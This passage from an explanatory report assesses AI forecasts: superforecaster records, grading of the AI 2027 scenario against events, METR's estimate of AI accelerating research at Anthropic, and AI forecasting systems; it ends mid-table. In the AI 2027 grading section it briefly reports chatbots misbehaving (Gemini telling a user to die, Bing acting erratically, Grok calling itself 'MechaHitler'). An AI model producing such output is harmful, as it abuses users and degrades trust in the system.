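Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. They modestly underestimated AI's use at work, expecting it to assist with about 4% of tasks by the end of 2025, when the figure was 5.7%. So far, people who expected society to change slowly have been mostly right. People who expected faster progress were not right about everything, and Todd's own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies,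 may turn out too high.

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he marks several of his own forecasts as badly wrong, and most of the misses he lists involve published numbers that anyone can check.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Superforecasters usually start with base rates, and the base rate from AI's history was misleading. McCluskey reports that many superforecasters in the XPT suspected the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He thought that people who knew AI mainly from the news would see a technology that had been described as thirty years away for 75 years. Sceptics also remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts had predicted.

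This is a sensible way to approach an unfamiliar subject, and it probably helped superforecasters on hydrogen, carbon capture, GDP and jobs, but the same caution made their forecasts worse on benchmarks and revenue. Past experience also supports more than one forecast, because it includes both decades of disappointed hopes for AI and years of rapidly rising test scores. Epoch AI thinks that the AI Digest forecasters missed on Cybench partly because they relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

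A related mistake is to assume that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. Todd writes that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise two points in one year and predicts two more for the next will forecast too low a score until the benchmark is nearly solved.

The superforecasters' lack of knowledge about AI explains part of their record. The AI experts in the XPT assigned more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters did to the AI outcomes that occurred. The leaders of AI companies, who see the next generation of models before anyone else, came even closer to what happened. Todd estimates that a reader would have done well to expect whatever these leaders predicted for the next six months to happen in six to eighteen months. But the leaders were easy to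 discount because they also have money to raise and products to sell.

But knowing the field was not enough to forecast it well. The researchers who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in the 2050s had all published at leading AI conferences. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers in a similar 2022 survey expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. It could do so by 2023 or 2024. A specialist in one kind of algorithm has no particular reason to be good at predicting the whole field, as noted in the review.

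For the forecasts made in 2025, Todd emphasises a change in the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody could be sure whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, but it meant the forecasts would be wrong whichever trend held. If the old rate had returned, they would have been too fast. This explanation can't account for the XPT's forecasts, because its participants stopped updating in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

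The best defence of the superforecasters is that the questions were few and closely related. On the four AI questions in the XPT, the experts gave the actual result more probability than the superforecasters did, by a factor of 2.3 on MATH and 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 on the others. If the questions were independent, someone who began with no preference could multiply these ratios and get odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts had the better picture of AI. If all four results came from one surprise, that large language models improved faster than expected, they count as little more than one question, and the odds are between 2 and 4 to 1. The right odds are somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower figure.

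Revenue, coding scores and time horizons are related in the same way, because better models raise all three. They also come from one period of very fast progress. If AI had stalled in 2023, the cautious forecasters would look wise and their critics would look gullible, as the hydrogen experts do now.

But the forecasts were too low more than once. Superforecasters in 2022 could not have known about ChatGPT, but forecasters in 2025 had seen three years of results that beat expectations, and most were still too low. This looks more like a habit of expecting surprising progress to slow down than like bad luck. It is a reason to adjust superforecasters' near-term forecasts of AI capabilities, but not their GDP forecasts, toward faster progress, though it is hard to say by how much.

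The next large group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The log penalty will be 4.6 for the superforecasters and 2.4 for the experts if he has, and 0.01 and 0.09 if he hasn't.

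## Grading AI 2027 against events, 2026

*AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 and attaches dates and figures to many of its events, so by early 2026 the AI Futures Project could compare the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. In February it judged that events were well behind the scenario, and in November it found them ahead on one important measure. AI progress sped up in between, but the evidence and the grading method also changed.

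### The February grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers 15 numerical predictions. For each one, the team estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If the scenario takes eight months to reach some level and real progress takes ten, the multiplier is 0.8. The team's overall figure was about 0.65, or roughly two-thirds of the predicted speed.

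The individual results varied widely:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except probably in the size of the largest single training run. The team guessed that no company had yet done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but the team was very unsure because companies reveal so little about training.

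The grading compared the same measurements of coding time horizons with two predicted paths, which gave two multipliers for the pace of progress. The first was one central path from the 2025 forecasting model, which leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story. Real AI systems were improving at 1.04 times the pace of that path, slightly faster than predicted. The second was the line on the chart that originally accompanied the story, which a coding error had distorted. That line rose faster, so the multiplier was only 0.66, meaning that real progress was about a third slower than the chart predicted.

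The overall figure also depends on how the team averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the team preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gives 58–66%. For example, suppose the seven computing power predictions all have a multiplier of 1, and the other eight, spread over four categories, all have 0.53. The plain mean is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.53)/15 = 0.75. The mean of the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.53)/5 = 0.62, because computing power counts for a fifth of the total instead of nearly half.

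The team had a good reason for this choice, because it was fairly confident about how much computing power companies would have and much less confident about how capable AI would become with it. The choice also doesn't look self-serving, since it produced a lower multiplier, meaning that reality lagged further behind the scenario. But the team explained its weights only in the grading, and another grader could have reported 84% from the same 15 results.

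### Stretching the calendar

Kokotajlo's team uses the multiplier both to grade and to forecast. It writes a detailed trajectory, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then adjusts the later dates to match the pace of events so far.

In AI 2027, takeoff runs from January to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted speed, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which shifted the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Before that adjustment, the other method of averaging, which gives 84% instead of 65%, would have put the start of takeoff in May 2027, seven months earlier than December.

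Dividing by 0.65 stretches every month of the scenario equally, which makes sense only if the scenario is right about everything except its overall speed. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, but the events of 2027 depend on AI accelerating AI research so much that each improvement speeds up the next. The early predictions could have come true on schedule, giving a multiplier of 1, even if that acceleration never happens.

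A multiplier below 1 also fits what the team said at launch. In the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, the team thought there was about an 80% chance that the world would move more slowly than the story.

### Claims without numbers

The team also judged, passage by passage, the claims without figures, and found most of them on pace. In the story, companies advertise agents that can order a burrito, but the agents struggle to win regular users. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation in which it booked a trip, and it did struggle to win users. The story also has people giving coding agents instructions through workplace chat programs. Coding agents became popular, as predicted, but the team doubted that many people were using them this way.

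In AI 2027, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The team put the real lead among American companies at no more than two months. It gave itself little credit for predicting that companies would train models to follow a written specification of good behaviour, because companies were already doing so when the scenario came out.

AI 2027 predicted that in late 2025, AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die and Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself "MechaHitler" in public. The team called this a potential counterexample, but a footnote in the scenario had limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not encourage. Grok's behaviour came partly from users' prompts and partly from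 the chatbot itself. The team left the question open, though a forecasting tournament would have required a yes or a no.

### August's higher marks

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their AI Futures Project colleague Brendan Halstead (2026) reported that by August 2026 the team thought reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the 21 months to January 2027 would become 28, and full automation of coding would come in August 2027.

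The rise from 65% is hard to interpret because the AI Futures Project had changed the list of predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 as out of date, and it left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data. Removing the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified would tend to raise the average, but the dropped compute predictions were mostly on pace, so removing them would tend to lower it.

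The largest error was about public opinion. The scenario predicted that more people would consider AI an important issue by this time, but the survey the team had chosen as its measure showed no increase. The team thought people were paying much more attention to AI than a year earlier and wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. It may be right, but its doubts about the survey are less convincing because it raised them only after the prediction failed.

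The story's section on mid-2026, called "China Wakes Up", also matched events poorly. In it, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The team had seen no sign of this. The team also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that the story gives OpenBrain, which is meant to withstand criminal gangs and disgruntled employees.

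### The team's own forecasts, December 2025 to August 2026

The team kept revising its forecasts while it graded the scenario, and now focused on the automated coder, a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The first revision, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), moved the dates later. With median inputs, its new forecasting model gave 2032 for a superhuman coder, whereas the old one had given 2027 or 2028. Most of the shift came from a change in the modelling rather than from events in 2025. The team now expected AI to speed up research much less in the years before it could do all the coding.

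Lifland then added about a year and a half to the new model's date for the automated coder, mainly because the model might contain mistakes or leave out a shortage of data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. The model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away. He mostly followed the model, although he had written his successful 2021 essay almost entirely by intuition.

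Within months the dates moved back. These are the two forecasters' medians for the automated coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the revised forecasts. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and METR had revised its set of tasks in a way that made the trend steeper. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months.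 Roughly a third of his revision therefore reflects a changed opinion about what an automated coder would need.

Time horizons were also becoming hard to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours at 50% success, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show its limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

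Partly for such reasons, the team added other methods in August. Its favourite starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* the uplift at which a company has an automated coder, and *d* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles, the remaining time is

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and lead to May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows. In a METR study, AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought those figures too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic estimated an average of 4.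 With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods. The team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views, although it had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift inputs.

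### Five months ahead

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had worked there from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's main findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's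 models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. (If AI supplies 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the speedup is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) They calculated that this speedup came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, which reaches it in April 2027.

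This 1.7 applies to all progress, including progress from more computing power, so it is harder to reach than a 1.7-fold speedup of software research alone. In the team's 2025 forecast, better algorithms supplied half of all progress, so software research must go 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress (2.4 + 1)/2 = 1.7 times as fast. The scenario has software research going 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026.

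On this measure, the world had taken 19 months to get as far as the scenario does in 24, a pace multiplier of 24/19, or 1.26. The team regraded only this measure, but the events of 2027 depend on it most. In August, the multiplier for AI's help with software research had been far lower than the others.

The forecasts moved sharply as a result. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. This milestone comes after the automated coder and is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. By November everyone who worked on the update thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.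 They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

In December 2025, the team lengthened its forecast mainly because it expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation. If METR's estimate is right, that was a mistake, because the early speedup has been larger than the team expected. Kokotajlo had overruled his own intuition in favor of the model, but his intuition now looks more accurate.

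### The price of a 4% forecast

Even the team's most aggressive model in August, the one with Kokotajlo's inputs, assigned less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Under the log score, a forecast of exactly 4% for an event that happens receives a penalty of −ln(0.04) = 3.22, compared with 1.61 for a forecast of 20% and 0.69 for one of 50%.

An honest forecaster who says 4% expects an average penalty of 0.04 × 3.22 + 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.17. One such surprise therefore adds as much penalty as the forecaster expects from about 19 questions of this kind. It doesn't prove that the model was bad, since events with a 4% chance do happen. But if another forecaster had given the event 20%, this result alone would have raised the odds in their favor fivefold.

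There are reasons for caution about applying the full penalty. METR produced the 1.7 figure, and the team looked up its model's probability for that threshold afterwards. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and someone who sees only an even chance that the true speedup is at least 1.7 should apply about half the penalty, 1.6. Finally, the 4% came from a model, and the forecasters adjusted the model's outputs before stating their own beliefs.

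Superforecasters and most experts had underestimated progress in AI, and this time the group best known for expecting fast progress did too. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

### Obstacles to a fair score

The *AI 2027* team's most important forecast, of when a superhuman coder will arrive, will be weak evidence of its skill whatever happens, because the forecast can be tested only once. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain can be tested on hundreds of days. Suppose one person gave a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 and another gave 40%. If it arrives by then, the odds shift 2 to 1 in favour of the person who said 40%. If it doesn't, they shift only 4 to 3 the other way.

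Grading more predictions adds little information when the same cause drives them. The seven compute predictions rest largely on the assumption that companies would keep buying chips at a certain rate. Capability, revenue and valuation also tend to rise together. The 15 predictions may contain as much information as four or five independent ones, but nobody can say exactly how many without a theory of how they are connected.

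The team has often graded itself harshly. In February, it chose the lower of two averages and published the 4%. Lenient grading is more of a risk with loose verdicts such as "seems correct", because an author knows what the sentence was supposed to mean. In the story, the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. The August update on the project's own site cites a real gap of about seven months, while a cross-posted version cites about four. Both versions call the prediction basically right.

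A grader can also change the starting point. In February the multiplier for AI's speedup of software research was about 17%, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025 since writing the scenario. In a METR experiment, open-source developers had taken longer on tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. Suppose the scenario starts with a speedup of 1.10 and predicts 1.25 by the end of the year, and later evidence puts the true figures at 1.02 and 1.12. The speedup has risen by 0.10 instead of 0.15, or 67% of the predicted pace. But compared with the original starting point, it has risen by only 0.02, or 13%. Both figures are correct, but the 13% includes the scenario's error about where AI stood at the start, while the 67% measures only how well it predicted the rate of change.

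The speedup is also hard to grade because nobody can observe it. Measuring it directly would require a second Anthropic that did the same research without AI. Researchers use indirect measures instead, and these disagree. In informal polls on the company's internal chat system, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing its small sample and question framing.

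Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead started from Anthropic's statement that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of the job, so this does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, then applied several standard economic models. Under all of them, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

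Some claims are too vague to settle even with good data. In *AI 2027*, the models of late 2025 could give substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. The team judged this claim on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their ratings of the danger. A reader objected that the companies had done so as a precaution, and that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule the danger out. Whether help is "substantial" depends on who receives it and what they could have done without it, and the scenario specifies neither.

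Companies also hold much of the best evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact it and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article also cites a sceptic who thought the published version was missing too much, and critics who doubt METR can be an effective check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access to the models, and that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points.

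METR warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, so real improvement may be smaller. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive by comparison. The finding that events were five months ahead of *AI 2027* therefore depends on an uncertain estimate from data that outsiders cannot examine. It is still better evidence than staff surveys or the team's guesses in February, because METR saw the redacted material and concluded that it supported the estimate.

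Conditional forecasts are also hard to grade, because nobody can score them if the condition isn't met. In August the team announced that its forecasts assumed AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. It admitted that it had not made this clear and that its supplementary materials had implied the opposite. The November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. The overall forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. If the forecaster publishes only the 60%, governments intervene and the milestone does not arrive, the forecaster can excuse the miss by calling the intervention a substantial slowdown, unless the terms specify how long a delay, at how many companies, counts as substantial.

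A widely read scenario can affect the events it describes. The November update calls for pausing, or at least substantially slowing, the most advanced AI development. If its readers brought that about, the dates in *AI 2027* would turn out wrong because people had taken them seriously. Gary Marcus argues in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that such stories distract from the flaws in AI companies' claims and give more power to the companies racing hardest toward AGI. If he is right, the scenario could instead help to fulfil itself. Both effects may exist, but nobody can measure either without knowing what would have happened if *AI 2027* had not been published.

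### Outside graders

People outside the AI Futures Project began checking the scenario within months, and two of them drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same few weeks. In August 2025, *tdko's shortform* noted that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, while the chart beside the story had it reaching four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, while the story projected 85% by the end of that month. tdko took the time horizon as strong evidence against the accelerating curve. But that chart contained the coding error, so the result was evidence against the published chart more than against the forecasting model.

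*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written about a month later, judged the early predictions "substantially vindicated" and put progress about one month behind schedule. This was more generous than the team's own grading, which put the best SWE-bench score at the end of the year at 81%, still below the 85% predicted for August. A one-month delay is significant so early in the scenario, because events it places four months after publication had taken five, or 0.8 times the predicted pace. At that pace, the events it places in January 2027 would happen in June 2027.

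By April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker* offered a more systematic check. It gives each prediction its own page with the original claim, the evidence on both sides and what would change the verdict. It rates each prediction as confirmed, ahead, on track, behind, emerging or not yet testable. AI agents gather evidence and draft updates every week, and the project's founder, who has no connection with the scenario team, approves every change of status. These labels are easier to understand than a single percentage, and the visible history makes it harder to revise a verdict quietly. But the founder partly calibrates the labels against the AI Futures Project's own grading, so the two sets of grades are not fully independent.

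Marcus's verdict depended on when he made it. He declared the scenario postponed after the team had moved its forecasts later, and said that even Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. That was a fair reading of Kokotajlo's median at the time, though the median was only slightly later than 2029. Within a year the team was predicting 2027 again.

All these graders looked back at events and decided how well the text fitted them. Forecasting platforms let people commit themselves beforehand. On Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small market that uses play money, traders in early 2026 gave these chances:

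| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| The leading company earns $45 billion in 2026 | 70% |
| Mainstream opinion shifts to "AI is the next big thing" | 62% |
| AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches | 48% |
| A public model trained with 10²⁷ calculations by the end of 2025 | 28% |
| The Chinese government nationalises AI research | 9% |

These probabilities add up to 2.17, so the traders expected about two of the five to come true. They were much more doubtful about China than AI 2027 is, and by August the AI Futures Project agreed that its section on China had not matched events. But two of the questions are nearly as vague as the sentences they came from, and someone will have to decide what counts as mainstream opinion.

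Metaculus has a series of questions about the scenario's main claims on AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. The scenario's authors advised on the questions. Each question has a written resolution rule and many people can answer it, so Metaculus can score forecasters relative to one another. These scores rate the forecasters' probabilities, but *AI 2027* gives no probability for most of its events. A correct forecast that one of those events is unlikely is little evidence of how good the scenario was.

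### What a proper score would require

For a scenario to be scored like a tournament forecast, its writers would, before publication, have to list the claims they wanted graded, give each a probability, and fix the weights so that seven predictions about computing power could not outweigh everything else. They would also have to name in advance the data that would settle each claim and an outside judge for disputes like the one over Grok.

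METR (2025) shows how precisely a single claim about AI acceleration needs to be defined. It asked forecasters whether, during some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress every four months as it had made in a year between 2018 and 2024. METR defined progress between two models by how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the later model using only the algorithms available when developers built the earlier one. The team would get about three months to adapt those algorithms to the extra power. Two judges could still disagree about the answer, because nobody will run the experiment, but they would be estimating the same quantity.

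A multiplier of 0.65 measures how far *AI 2027* was from events, but it doesn't show whether another forecast would have come closer. Suppose *AI 2027* had given a 60% chance that the SWE-bench score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025, and a 60% chance that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of the year. Suppose also that a simple trend forecast had given each claim a 30% chance. The first claim turned out to be false and the second true. *AI 2027* would receive Brier penalties of 0.36 and 0.16, for a total of 0.52, and the trend forecast would receive 0.09 and 0.49, for a total of 0.58. The totals are so close that these results would hardly favour either forecast.

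Conditional claims need rules for what happens if the condition fails, and preferably a separate probability that it will fail. Where the evidence is confidential, a trusted outsider could resolve the question without publishing the data, much as METR reported its overall estimate without the redacted material. Writers who expect to revise their estimate of where AI stands now, as this team did with coding uplift, could publish that estimate as a separate forecast. An error in it would then count against them only once and would not distort the score for their forecast of how fast AI progresses.

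## Standing forecasting teams and AI forecasters, 2026

*AI 2027* revised its forecasts every few months. Sentinel, which Nuño Sempere and Rai Sur founded to spot emerging catastrophes, publishes forecasts every week. Sempere leads its forecasters, and Sentinel lists three more from Samotsvety: Vidur Kapur, Tolga Bilge and someone identified only as Lisa. If the forecasters judge a danger high enough, they alert a separate emergency response team and then the public.

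### A weekly watch

Sentinel goes through millions of news items a week. Language models pick out the ones that look important, and forecasters estimate the probability of what might happen next. In the 20 April 2026 issue of *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026), the forecasters gave a pooled 14% chance that a cyberattack or hacking campaign would do more than $15 billion of damage within a year. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 25%. The forecasters also gave a 5% chance of losses of at least $78 billion.

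Sentinel usually prints the lowest and highest estimates beside the pooled one. In late October 2025, Sentinel (2025) listed all five estimates of the chance that Donald Trump would still be president in practice on 21 January 2029, the day after his term ends: 0.5%, 2%, 4%, 4% and 20%. The pooled figure was 3.3%, calculated as the geometric mean of the odds, which is Samotsvety's usual method. The ordinary mean would have been 6.1%.

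The same issue gave a 61% chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December. A week later Sentinel (2025) lowered this to 52%, close to the 50% on the betting site Polymarket. No strike came by the deadline, but US forces attacked Venezuela at the start of January. The two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.37 and 0.27, both worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received, although the forecasters had identified a real danger and were wrong by about a month. Scenarios with dates can also be judged wrong when an event they predict happens slightly late.

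This method is less suited to predicting when superhuman AI will arrive, because forecasters get no regular feedback on that question. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on 19 November that Sentinel had moved its date from 2031 to about 2028. Measured to the middle of each year, the expected wait fell from about four and a half years to one and a half. Croxton writes about AI speeding up AI research, perhaps in a runaway loop, but it is unclear how much this influenced Sentinel's forecasters.

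The AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines nine days earlier, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In his post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi notes that many people were reacting to the same report and thinks they should have changed their minds months before. If Sentinel was also reacting to it, the two groups' agreement adds little evidence beyond the report.

It is hard to tell how active Samotsvety still is. In July 2026 it was still inviting consulting requests on its website, but the front page listed no work with a recent date. It made its 2024 catastrophe forecasts for Sentinel, where several members now forecast regularly.

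### How an AI forecaster works

Sentinel uses language models to sort the news and people to judge the probabilities. Several startups, including FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, now use AI for the judging too. FutureSearch's human forecasters contributed to *AI 2027*. The startups usually build their systems on a frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude. They add a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through a long research process with prompts, search tools and advice on when to create subagents. Subagents are additional AI agents that each investigate part of the question.

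Scott Alexander described trying FutureSearch's forecasting system in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He asked for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, because some philanthropists had just started a project to end them. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 of credits, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. Its explanation listed steps that would all have to succeed: defeating more than 200 viruses, getting treatments through trials and approval, persuading people to use them regularly against a mild illness, and measuring the result in a country that doesn't routinely count colds.

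Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording. This agreement is reassuring but isn't evidence of accuracy, since all three may have relied on similar sources and made the same mistake.

Developers can also run a question through one model many times and pool the answers. Those runs probably share most of their errors, so pooling systems that use different models and sources should help more.

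### Results against the best people

In 2025 the best language models still trailed superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The test takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from regularly updated data, such as share prices.

By July 2026 the best AI systems were slightly behind the top professional forecasters. Alexander put the AI systems at about 31 and the forecasters at 36 on Metaculus's common scale for people and AI systems, where higher is better. The 36 comes from Metaculus's results. He got the 31 by extrapolating the trend for ordinary models to July and adding nine months of progress, Metaculus's estimate of the gain from a good scaffold. He expected the systems to close the gap in about six months. That implies a gain of about 0.8 points a month, so the scaffold accounts for roughly 7.5 of the 31 points.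 Several people in the field told him that nine months was too low.

People and AI systems compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which is held each season and has about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections or whether the United States will attack Iran. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Partway through the summer contest, two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, while Preseen's system had dropped to 40th.

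Fifty questions are too few to rank forecasters who are nearly equal. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better by an average of 0.01 per question, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the questions are independent, the better forecaster finishes ahead about 68% of the time after 50 questions and 93% after 500. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI system would win the summer cup. That is compatible with AI being as good as the best people, because the winner has to beat every other entrant.

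A later Astral Codex Ten post reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on both ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, and that ordinary models are about six months behind. The July results support a slightly weaker claim, that the best systems were close to top humans.

The low price may matter to scenario writers as much as the accuracy. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At $8 a question, probabilities for 200 events would cost a writer $1,600.

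### Probabilities for each branch

Separate forecasts for 200 events would not produce a probability for the story, because each event depends on earlier ones. Sentinel's April issue contains a short example of linked forecasts. Some US states have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states join to decide an election. The forecasters gave this compact a 12.5% chance of reaching that threshold by November 2028. If it does, and the Supreme Court rules on it, they gave a 35% chance that the court would approve it. If the court is certain to rule, the chance that the compact reaches the threshold and the court approves it is 0.125 × 0.35, or 4.4%.

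Errors that barely affect a tournament score can compound over a long chain of events. Suppose each of ten steps in a scenario has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, and a forecaster says 85% every time. This worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.05², or 0.0025, per question. But the forecaster's probability for the whole sequence is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, when the correct figure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

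AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around the autumn of 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten. They seemed not to fully understand conditionals. For instance, a forecaster could confuse the chance of court approval if the compact reaches the threshold (35%) with the chance that both happen (4.4%).

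The institute's researchers expected AI to improve at this gradually. They thought it was still worse than top superforecasters but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. They were running an experiment to measure this and expected results within a few months.

### Conditional and causal answers

A correct conditional forecast can still be a bad guide to decisions. Sentinel's forecasters put the chance of a US civil war by 2030 at 2% if the compact reaches its threshold and stands, and 1.6% if it doesn't reach it. That doesn't mean they thought the compact would cause the extra 0.4 points, because the political changes that would bring enough states into the compact might also affect the chance of a war.

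The difference matters most when somebody is choosing a policy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. Would such a restriction make a catastrophe less likely? Suppose that AI either causes an alarming incident first or does not, and that a restriction cuts the risk by 40% in both cases:

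| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of a restriction | Catastrophe risk with it | Catastrophe risk without it |
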